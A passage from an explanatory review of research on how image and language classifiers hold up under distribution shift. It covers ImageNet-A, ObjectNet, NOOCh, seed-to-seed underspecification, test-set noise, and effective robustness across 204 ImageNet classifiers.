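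| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 36.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 30.9% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 71.3% | 66.3% |

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-50 came last on it, behind even AlexNet, a 2012 network that is about 20 points less accurate on ordinary photographs. On ObjectNet, which was not filtered this way, ResNet-50 beat every network except CLIP. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 were equally accurate on ImageNet, but ViT-B/32 did better on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 did better on ObjectNet. Their ImageNet-A scores are a poor guide for a developer choosing between them, because the difference mostly reflects how closely each resembles the network used to filter the photographs.

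The filter also makes some remedies look better than they are. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each ImageNet-A photograph and cropped it to the centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Enlarging probably helps because many of the objects are small. But nearly any change of size would have raised accuracy somewhat, because Hendrycks and colleagues had already removed every photograph that their ResNet-50s classified correctly at the usual size.

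An ImageNet-A score can't go into the weighting formula from the first section. The formula requires a group of inputs that occurs in use and whose share *p* can be measured. The group here would be "photographs that two particular ResNet-50s got wrong and that students found clear". For the ResNet-50s themselves, the formula would be circular, because their accuracy on this group is zero by definition and *p* is their error rate, which the developer wanted to find.

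The dragonfly counts show how misleading the score could be if read as accuracy in use. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs because a network got at least one crop right or gave the right answer some confidence. A network could score 2% on the remaining photographs and still get most dragonflies right.

The mistakes carry over to other networks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this doesn't always happen in language tasks, where examples that fool BERT don't reliably fool even GPT-1, a weaker model. On ImageNet-A, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which weren't used in the filtering, scored 2.1% and 2.2%. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, scored 6.1%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer also trained only on ImageNet, scored 28.2%. So the photographs are hard for many networks, and very hard for those most like ResNet-50. The researchers take this as evidence of shared weaknesses.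 Some of the photographs may also just be difficult, since small or half-hidden objects would trouble almost any network.

Most of the remedies tested on ImageNet-A did little. The style-transfer training from the last section, which makes networks rely less on texture, raised ResNet-50's score by 0.13 percentage points. The best other way of altering training pictures raised it to 7.3%, and training first on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised it to 11.4%. Training on four-fifths of ImageNet-A gave no clear improvement on the remaining fifth, so the mistakes don't seem to follow a pattern that a network can easily learn to correct.

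### Household objects at assigned angles

For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), 5,982 online workers photographed objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object they had from ten described in words on their phone. The phone showed no example pictures, because these might have led workers to look for a typical chair or teapot. A program then assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 orientations. An animated box showed how to turn the object and stayed on the screen as a guide. Workers matched the box's orientation to within about 20 degrees.

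The workers took 95,824 photographs. The researchers checked each one by hand and kept 50,000, the same number as in the ImageNet test set. Many workers had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object (23%), or worked in shared premises where many people used the same backgrounds (20%). Another 10% showed the wrong room or contained private information. The researchers rejected a photograph only if it clearly broke the instructions, so objects that people find hard to recognise stayed in.

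ObjectNet has 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared categories, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95%, but they had the easier task of saying which objects were in the scene.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the assigned conditions. For each category, they ranked the rooms from best to worst by a network's accuracy, then averaged over categories. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best-ranked room than in the worst-ranked. The gap was also 15 points for viewpoint and 20 for orientation.

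This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ranking the rooms after seeing the results produces a gap even if rooms don't matter. The shared categories average 164 photographs each, or about 41 per room. With accuracy around 29%, chance alone would separate the best of four rooms from the worst by roughly 13 points, and the best of three viewpoints from the worst by about 9. The conditions may well matter a lot, but we can't tell how much from these averages.

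A second experiment gives better evidence that ObjectNet is difficult for reasons other than an unfamiliar style of photograph. The researchers retrained ResNet-152's last layer on some of ObjectNet's photographs and tested the model on others. Training on eight photographs per category raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 raised it to 50%. The researchers report that a handful of examples helps much more on most other datasets.

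ObjectNet's average accuracy doesn't measure how accurate a network would be in an ordinary home, because the dataset includes objects in rooms where people seldom keep them, such as a drill in a bathroom. But ObjectNet records the room, viewpoint and orientation assigned for each photograph, so a developer who knew how often these conditions occur in use could reweight the results, at least roughly. The dataset includes only objects that people can safely pick up and turn, so the results don't extend to beds, plants or anything outdoors.

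### Cropping ObjectNet to the object

ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs often include other objects too. A network that answers "table" for a banana on a table might be marked wrong even though the picture does contain a table. To find out how much this mattered, Borji (2021, *Contemplating real-world object classification*) drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from the categories it shares with ImageNet, and ran networks on the boxes alone.

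On cropped photographs, the networks scored 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported, recovering between about a quarter and a third of the original drop. But Borji didn't have the original code, and his networks scored lower on uncropped photographs than those in the original study. When he used his own code for both versions, cropping added 20 to 30 points. He estimates that even if the original scores rose by 30 points, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. Bananas are an extreme case, with accuracy rising from 27% to 70%.

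Cropping therefore removed a substantial part of the drop, perhaps more than half. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also found that cropping solidly improved its own networks' results. But a person drew the boxes, which show the network where to look, and a classifier in use often gets no such help. Borji also compared the cropped results with scores on uncropped ImageNet photographs, and those scores might have risen with cropping too. His result is a good estimate of how much clutter and framing contribute to the drop, but the uncropped score still matters to a developer whose users photograph cluttered rooms.

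Borji also found some wrong labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and many objects that people could recognise only after careful study. Some categories, such as bath towel and hand towel, are hard to tell apart. He doesn't say how many of the 18,574 photographs have these problems, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gap they explain.

In both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the object is mostly in the middle of the picture. Taesiri and colleagues divided each photograph into a three-by-three grid and measured how accurately ResNet-50 could classify crops centred on each square, choosing the best enlargement each time. Accuracy at the worst position was more than 20 points lower than at the centre on both sets, compared with a difference of at most about 5 points on the other sets they tested. A network could therefore improve on either set by relying more on the middle of the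 picture, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual forms or positions.

### Choosing photographs by a stated rule

A third approach is to use an existing collection's annotations to find unusual photographs in it. Madras and Zemel built NOOCh (Naturally-Occurring Out-of-context Challenge sets) from COCO this way, and the cows without grass in the first section come from NOOCh.

The first rule is based on surroundings that often appear with an object and take up more of the picture than it does, such as a road for cars or a dining table for bowls. A photograph counts as hard if it shows the object without these surroundings, or the surroundings without the object. For example, a photograph of the inside of an aeroplane is hard because it shows no sky, and so is one of a dinner table with many plates but no bowl. The second rule compares a photograph's captions with typical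 ones, using a language model to turn the captions into lists of numbers.

These rules select photographs without using any network's mistakes, so a tester can count how common such photographs are. Under the first rule, 1,539 of the 2,585 test photographs with a car are out of context, compared with 55 of the 451 with a kite, so "out of context" doesn't always mean rare. A tester could use these shares directly in the weighting formula, but only if the model will be used on photographs that resemble COCO's.

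Network errors do affect a later step, the choice of objects and surfaces. Madras and Zemel started with 171 and trained a classifier for each. Among those with enough hard photographs, they kept the 12 for which these photographs raised the classifier's average loss the most. Average results over the 12 therefore probably exaggerate how much unusual surroundings matter for objects in general. Within each of the 12, however, the hard photographs are a fair sample of those that fit the rule.

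Results on NOOCh can also be compared with those on the composite birds from the last section. Group DRO, the method that trains for the worst group, raised the ranking score on mismatched Waterbirds from 0.691 to 0.929. On NOOCh, its gain was less than a fifth as large under either rule. Waterbirds uses exactly the same groups for training and testing, but real photographs can be unusual in ways that no group label covers, and Group DRO helps much less with those.

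### Why newer models do better

Models trained on huge numbers of captioned web pictures have closed most of the gap. CLIP was already far ahead of the ImageNet-trained networks in the table, although its accuracy on ImageNet itself about matched ResNet-50's. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, describe a later model of the same kind from Meta, which classifies pictures by matching them to category names, without training on ImageNet's labels. One version scored 83.3% on ImageNet and 85.8% on the shared ObjectNet categories. After further training on videos paired with their titles and descriptions, the ObjectNet score was 87.1%. The final model averaged 86.6% over six tests, including ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

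ImageNet includes many dog breeds that are hard to tell apart, while the categories it shares with ObjectNet are household objects, so a higher score on ObjectNet than on ImageNet doesn't mean that odd angles have become easier than normal ones. Still, a model that scores 87% on ObjectNet clearly doesn't have the difficulty that ResNet-152 had when it scored 29%.

The most obvious explanation is the training data. Meta's researchers used 2.3 billion web pictures with captions, which must include many more angles, rooms and half-hidden objects than ImageNet does. Taesiri and colleagues explain CLIP's scores similarly. If this is right, the improvement is real and should carry over to similar pictures in practice, although the test pictures may no longer be unusual for the model.

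Training data could also contain the test photographs themselves, which would inflate the scores. This is a particular risk for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were on public websites before the dataset existed. ObjectNet's photographs were new in 2019 but have been online since. Barbu and colleagues forbade training on them and added a one-pixel red border to each so that developers could find copies in their training data.

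Bolya and colleagues also improved their results using the same collection of pictures, so more data can't be the whole explanation. Six changes to the training method, such as larger batches and a higher final resolution, together added 5.7 points to the average over the six tests. Cropping, brightening and flipping the training pictures more heavily added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. However, the researchers tracked their results on these same tests while deciding which changes to keep, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

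Scores on ImageNet-A should also rise as models become less like ResNet-50, because its photographs were the worst cases for that particular model. Taesiri and colleagues responded by filtering again with a stronger model, CLIP. Their dataset, ImageNet-Hard, contains photographs from seven existing test sets that CLIP got wrong at all 324 combinations of size and position they tried. Models that worked at the usual resolution scored below 19% on it. ImageNet-Hard has the same limitation as ImageNet-A, because its photographs were also selected using one model's errors.

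### Failures too rare to find

Suppose a model eventually gets every photograph in a test right. How often might it still fail? If its true failure rate is *q* and the *n* trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

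Such numbers matter when a single failure could do great harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses "black swans", rare inputs that make an AI system misbehave catastrophically. An evaluation may miss them even though they are common enough to turn up in use. For example, if one input in 100,000 causes a failure, a test with 10,000 randomly drawn inputs has about a 90% chance of finding none, but a system that handles a million inputs would fail about ten times.

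The limit applies only to the kind of inputs the tester sampled. A perfect score on all 50,000 ObjectNet photographs would put the failure rate below 0.006%, but only for household objects that workers photograph in randomly assigned rooms and positions. It would not set a limit for photographs from users of a shopping app. To get that limit, the tester would have to sample at random from the photographs those users send.

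The trials must also be independent. A thousand photographs taken against the same few backgrounds contain much less information about other people's homes than one photograph from each of a thousand homes, so the 3/*n* limit would be far too optimistic for the first set. This is one reason it made sense for Barbu and colleagues to throw out the photographs from shared premises.

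## Identically trained models that differ only under stress

Most of the studies described so far trained each kind of network only once. Retraining on the same data would probably have barely changed the held-out score, but it might have changed the stress-test score a lot. D'Amour and colleagues studied this problem, called underspecification.

### One growth rate, many epidemics

The simplest example is an epidemic forecast. A standard model divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone is susceptible, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious.

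dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Early in the epidemic nearly everybody is susceptible, so S is close to N and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. That fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2) and β = 0.7 with D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

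D'Amour and colleagues generated the case counts from this model, so the forecaster has the right equations and lacks only the two numbers. The fitting program still returned very different forecasts depending on its starting value for D. Epidemiologists address this problem by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

When training is underspecified, a model that uses a shortcut and one that doesn't score equally well on held-out data, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. This differs from the case where the shortcut improves the score. If a skin-cancer classifier scores higher on held-out data by using surgical ink, for example, we would expect every well-trained classifier to use the ink.

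### Fifty copies of one network

D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification in real systems by retraining a model several times and changing only the random seed, which sets random choices such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. They confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal, then run stress tests. They count a spread in stress-test scores as evidence of underspecification if it is large, is not predicted by held-out scores, and reflects systematic differences between the models.

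They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet this way. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 separate times. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points. The damaged pictures come from ImageNet-C and are the ordinary test pictures with simulated damage at the strongest setting.

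| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50s should be about 11 points apart on pixelated pictures and half a point apart on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures had no clear correlation with accuracy on damaged ones, so a developer couldn't have used it to pick the models that handle damage better. BiT was far more accurate on damaged pictures, but its runs still differed from one another, and on pictures with changed contrast they differed more than the ResNet-50s did.

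On ObjectNet, a dataset of household objects photographed at odd angles, the ResNet-50s' accuracy varied by only 0.2 points. Nearly all the runs had similarly low accuracy, so an unlucky seed can't explain it.

### One hundred BERTs

The largest differences appear in language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one BERT model, already pretrained on general text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular task) on the MNLI sentence pairs 100 separate times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

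They then tested the models on HANS, the template sentences that defeat word matching. These are some of the results for pairs where the right answer is *non-entailment*:

| Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
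| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The one BERT model in the original HANS study got every subject-object swap wrong, like the worst of these models. But some of these runs got most of the swaps right, so the original result doesn't show that BERT never learns from MNLI that swapping subject and object matters. The result for passives, in the last row, is much more dependable, since all 100 models failed.

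McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small details determine which one a run reaches. They expected even more variation if BERT's pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. HANS scores varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, and a model's rank on MNLI was almost unrelated to its rank on HANS (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order).

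They also fine-tuned these models to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly the models' associations between gender and profession correlated with US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs, while task scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. Some runs acquired a strong gender association even though the training data evidently didn't require one.

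### Real differences and lucky test sets

Two equally good models will usually get different scores on a finite test because they make mistakes on different items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) examines how much of the variation between runs is this kind of noise. Jordan trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test pictures. He then split these pictures in half and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average, so their higher scores on the first half were mostly luck with those particular pictures.

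Jordan also derived a way to separate noise from real differences. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get picture i wrong, and n the number of pictures. If a network's mistake on one picture is unrelated to its mistakes on the others, the variance of the test score between runs is

(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all pictures.

Any variance beyond this comes from real differences in the networks' accuracy on new pictures of the same kind. (The exact estimate multiplies the excess by n/(n − 1), which is almost 1.) For CIFAR-10, the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the networks' true accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

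He repeated the analysis with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet and estimated the real standard deviation on five test sets:

| Test set | Real standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (new pictures meant to match ImageNet) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (includes many sketch-like pictures) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 0.257 points |

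Real differences between runs are therefore five to eight times as large on the three shifted sets as on ImageNet. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' interpretation, although Jordan says nobody knows why the variance rises. The differences are still small. Two randomly chosen runs would differ by about 0.2 points on ObjectNet, which hardly matters compared with the 40-point drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet.

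Noise can't explain the larger differences on pixelated pictures or HANS. With 50,000 pixelated pictures, independent mistakes would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points, but D'Amour and colleagues observed 2.4. For the 1,000 subject-object swaps in HANS, the limit is 1.6 points, and the observed standard deviation was 17. However, all the swaps follow one template, so the models might differ less on more natural sentences.

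### Smaller tests in medicine

Noise is harder to rule out in D'Amour and colleagues' medical examples. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initial weights at fine-tuning. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test.

But there were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. If mistakes were independent, that difference in size alone would make the spread about 3.6 times as large (the square root of 3,712/287). The researchers compared the two spreads with a statistical test and got a p-value of 0.007. The statistical test allows for uncertainty in both spreads, but it may not fully allow for the extra spread that a smaller test set produces.

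The researchers also checked how often the disease was present at each level of risk predicted by two of the models. The two models' results were nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. This difference could matter to a doctor who relies on the predicted risk, even if both models ranked patients equally well.

The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. To see whether the small size of these groups explained this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels and measured how much the models' accuracy varied on the resulting random groups.

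| Skin type (II is lighter, V darker) | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV showed more variation between seeds than chance would easily explain. Even if seeds had no special effect on any skin type, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory. There were too few photographs of type V to establish much about it.

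Arbitrary choices other than the seed can have the same effect, even in simple models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a modeller keeps one from each cluster, and the 1,000 models differed in which ones they kept. The models were about equally accurate for British people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their accuracy varied far more for people the researchers classed as non-British. The correlation between the models' accuracy rankings in the two groups was only 0.135.

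### Language models trained more than once

Recent work on language models shows that the pretraining seed can affect what a model learns later. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The statements identified the cities only by code numbers, so the models had to infer the map from the distances and other facts given. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

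The median model got 89% of new questions of this kind right. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%, although all had finished pretraining with nearly the same loss. For most of the models the researchers checked, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park traced the difference to how a model represents the map internally. When they trained two poor models to match a good model's internal representations, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers in pretraining but represent the cities differently enough to perform very differently on a later task. These models were tiny, but copying representations also helped Pythia-160M,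 an ordinary language model with 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its accuracy on unfamiliar questions that require combining two facts rose from 26% to 40%.

Average scores can hide disagreement between models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, but agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Measures of gender bias varied a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models, but they didn't test this explanation with a method like Jordan's.

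Larger models seem to depend less on the seed, at least for abilities that they learn reliably. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions become more alike again across seeds late in training, while those of the smallest models never do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and trained them further on news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the model with half a billion parameters split into a group that almost never gave a valid answer and a group that scored at least as well as guessing. All 80 runs of the model three times as large learned to answer. This supports the idea that size makes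 success more likely, but resetting two layers is a much smaller change than repeating all of pretraining.

Larger models still have this problem, though. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order was the same. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) were within 0.5 points of each other on average across ordinary tasks, but differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test.

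Fine-tuning a much larger model can also give unstable results. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of Greek questions. The low-scoring model left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so formatting may explain part of the gap. All three reasoned in Greek, which suggests that the recipe determines the language of reasoning more reliably than accuracy.

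None of these studies repeated the full pretraining of a model with more than 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how different today's leading models would be if their developers trained them again.

### A score for one model, not for its recipe

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints", meaning particular sets of trained weights. This isn't a problem for somebody deciding whether to use a finished model, because they will use the same weights that were tested. But they need to repeat the test when the developer retrains the model, even if the training procedure hasn't changed. Reusing the old random seed may not reproduce the model's behavior if anything else changes. When Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of a long training run, the resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test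 pictures, compared with 5.19% for an entirely different seed.

Claims about a training method need several runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes that turned out to be smaller than the gap between seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference a researcher wants to detect, the number of runs needed for each recipe is about

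2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their estimate of σ was 4.4 points, so confirming their largest difference, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each recipe. On the HANS subject-object swaps, where σ is 17 points, detecting a 10-point improvement would take about 61. A method that raises one BERT's score on those swaps from 10% to 30% may have done nothing at all.

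A developer who trains a model several times could keep the run that does best on a stress test. This makes more sense than choosing by held-out score, since the differences under stress are more likely to be real. But the best run on one test may be ordinary on another. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models, HANS scores had almost no correlation with scores on other stress tests for language inference, and Jordan found almost no correlation between ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch scores. The developer also needs fresh test items to measure the chosen model, because its top score probably includes some luck.

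How much the choice between these models matters in use depends on the share of inputs that break the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues' best and worst models differed by 50 points on HANS pairs where complete word overlap is misleading. Such pairs make up 0.07% of MNLI, so the models' overall accuracy on similar text would differ by about 0.04 points. If such pairs made up 10% of inputs, the difference would be 5 points, assuming the HANS scores carried over.

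Developers can also supply information that the training data lack, as epidemiologists do when they measure how long patients stay infectious. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Two models of different types sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced cancer stage when all else was equal, contrary to what doctors expect. The researchers asked clinicians which features should only raise or only lower the predicted chance of survival, and built these rules into one type of model without hurting its predictive performance. We would expect this result if models with and without the rules could fit the data equally well, whereas removing a shortcut that improves predictions on the data would normally reduce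 held-out accuracy.

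## Whether synthetic tests predict natural shifts: 204 image classifiers

Edited and damaged pictures are easy to make, so they would be a convenient test if a model's score on them predicted its accuracy on new, unedited pictures. The largest test of this idea, on 204 image classifiers, builds on a simpler experiment. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

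### Collecting ImageNet a second time

The researchers took candidate photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, and used only those uploaded in a similar period. Online workers saw a grid of 48 photographs for one category and selected those that showed it, even if the object was partly hidden. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained some photographs from the original test set, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each category, they chose ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original photographs. The resulting set of 10,000 photographs is called ImageNetV2.

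Accuracy fell by about 10 to 14 points, but the networks stayed in nearly the same order.

| Network | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

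A straight line summarises the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For ResNet-152 it gives 66.7%, close to the 67.0% observed.

Sampling error is only about one point with 10,000 photographs, so it can't explain the drop. Each extra point on the old test came with 1.11 extra points on the new one, which is evidence against a more worrying explanation, that researchers had tuned their networks to the original test photographs over years of competition. Such tuning should have made later networks gain less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that tuning inflated every network's score by about the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new photographs are slightly harder.

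To see how much the choice of photographs matters, they made two other test sets from the same candidates.

| How they chose the ten photographs per category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

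The 14-point spread is about as large as the range between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and similar networks. A straight line still fitted well on all three sets, so this choice affected the networks' scores much more than their ranking.

Selection frequency alone doesn't explain the drop. The original photographs averaged 0.71, slightly below the matched set's 0.73, yet networks did 12 points better on them. Noise in the votes may be part of the reason, because a Flickr search returns many poor matches and some get seven votes out of ten by luck. A new photograph with a frequency of 0.7 may therefore be a worse example of its category than an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency.

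Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty τ and each network a skill *s*, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A new test set changes μ and σ but not *s*. After applying the inverse of Φ (the probit scale), both accuracies are linear functions of *s*, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a single number describes each network, but a network that relies on a shortcut would need a second, because its accuracy also depends on how often the cue is right.

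### Accuracy above the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The classifiers included 78 ordinary ones, 86 intended to be robust, and 30 trained on much more data.

The researchers call a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images. Their natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video frames. They call a shift synthetic if somebody modified existing images to test robustness. Their synthetic shifts included style transfer, small changes optimised to fool a network, and 38 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and simulated fog.

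Taori and colleagues wanted to measure robustness separately from ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, but it also loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate the two, they fitted a curve β to the ordinary classifiers. For a classifier with ordinary accuracy *x*, β(x) is the shifted accuracy that we would expect. The effective robustness of a classifier *f* is the difference between its actual and expected shifted accuracy:

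ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

For example, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which learned partly from 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. The curve predicts a loss of 8.6 points for a classifier with the same ordinary accuracy. Its shifted accuracy was therefore 8.6 − 7.5 = 1.1 points above the predicted value, β, and this difference is its effective robustness.

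A network's effective robustness depends on the shape of the baseline curve. Recht and colleagues' straight line predicts 90.8% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a network that scores 100% on the original test, so it predicts a loss of at least 9.2 points for any network. The network discussed above would have an effective robustness of at least 1.7 points against that line. Taori and colleagues fitted their curve on a scale similar to the probit, so the expected loss shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Gains of a point or two in very accurate networks therefore depend partly on how the researchers drew the baseline.

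A training method can also raise a network's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests. The study therefore also reports relative robustness, which is how much the method changes the network's accuracy on the shifted test. Of the two models above, the one with 76% is still the better choice for data like the shifted test.

### Damaged pictures and new photographs

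Many of the 86 robust classifiers did better on damaged pictures than their ordinary accuracy predicted, an advantage called effective robustness, but this rarely helped on ImageNetV2. Among all classifiers outside the ordinary group, effective robustness to damage had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For effective robustness to optimised attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. The researchers reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

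These correlations are low partly because there was little variation to predict. The ordinary classifiers lay almost exactly on the ImageNetV2 curve, and even the best of the highly accurate classifiers were only about two points above it. Sampling error alone can move a score on 10,000 photographs by a point. Resisting damage brought no large benefit on ImageNetV2, but damage tests might still predict the results of a shift on which classifiers differ more.

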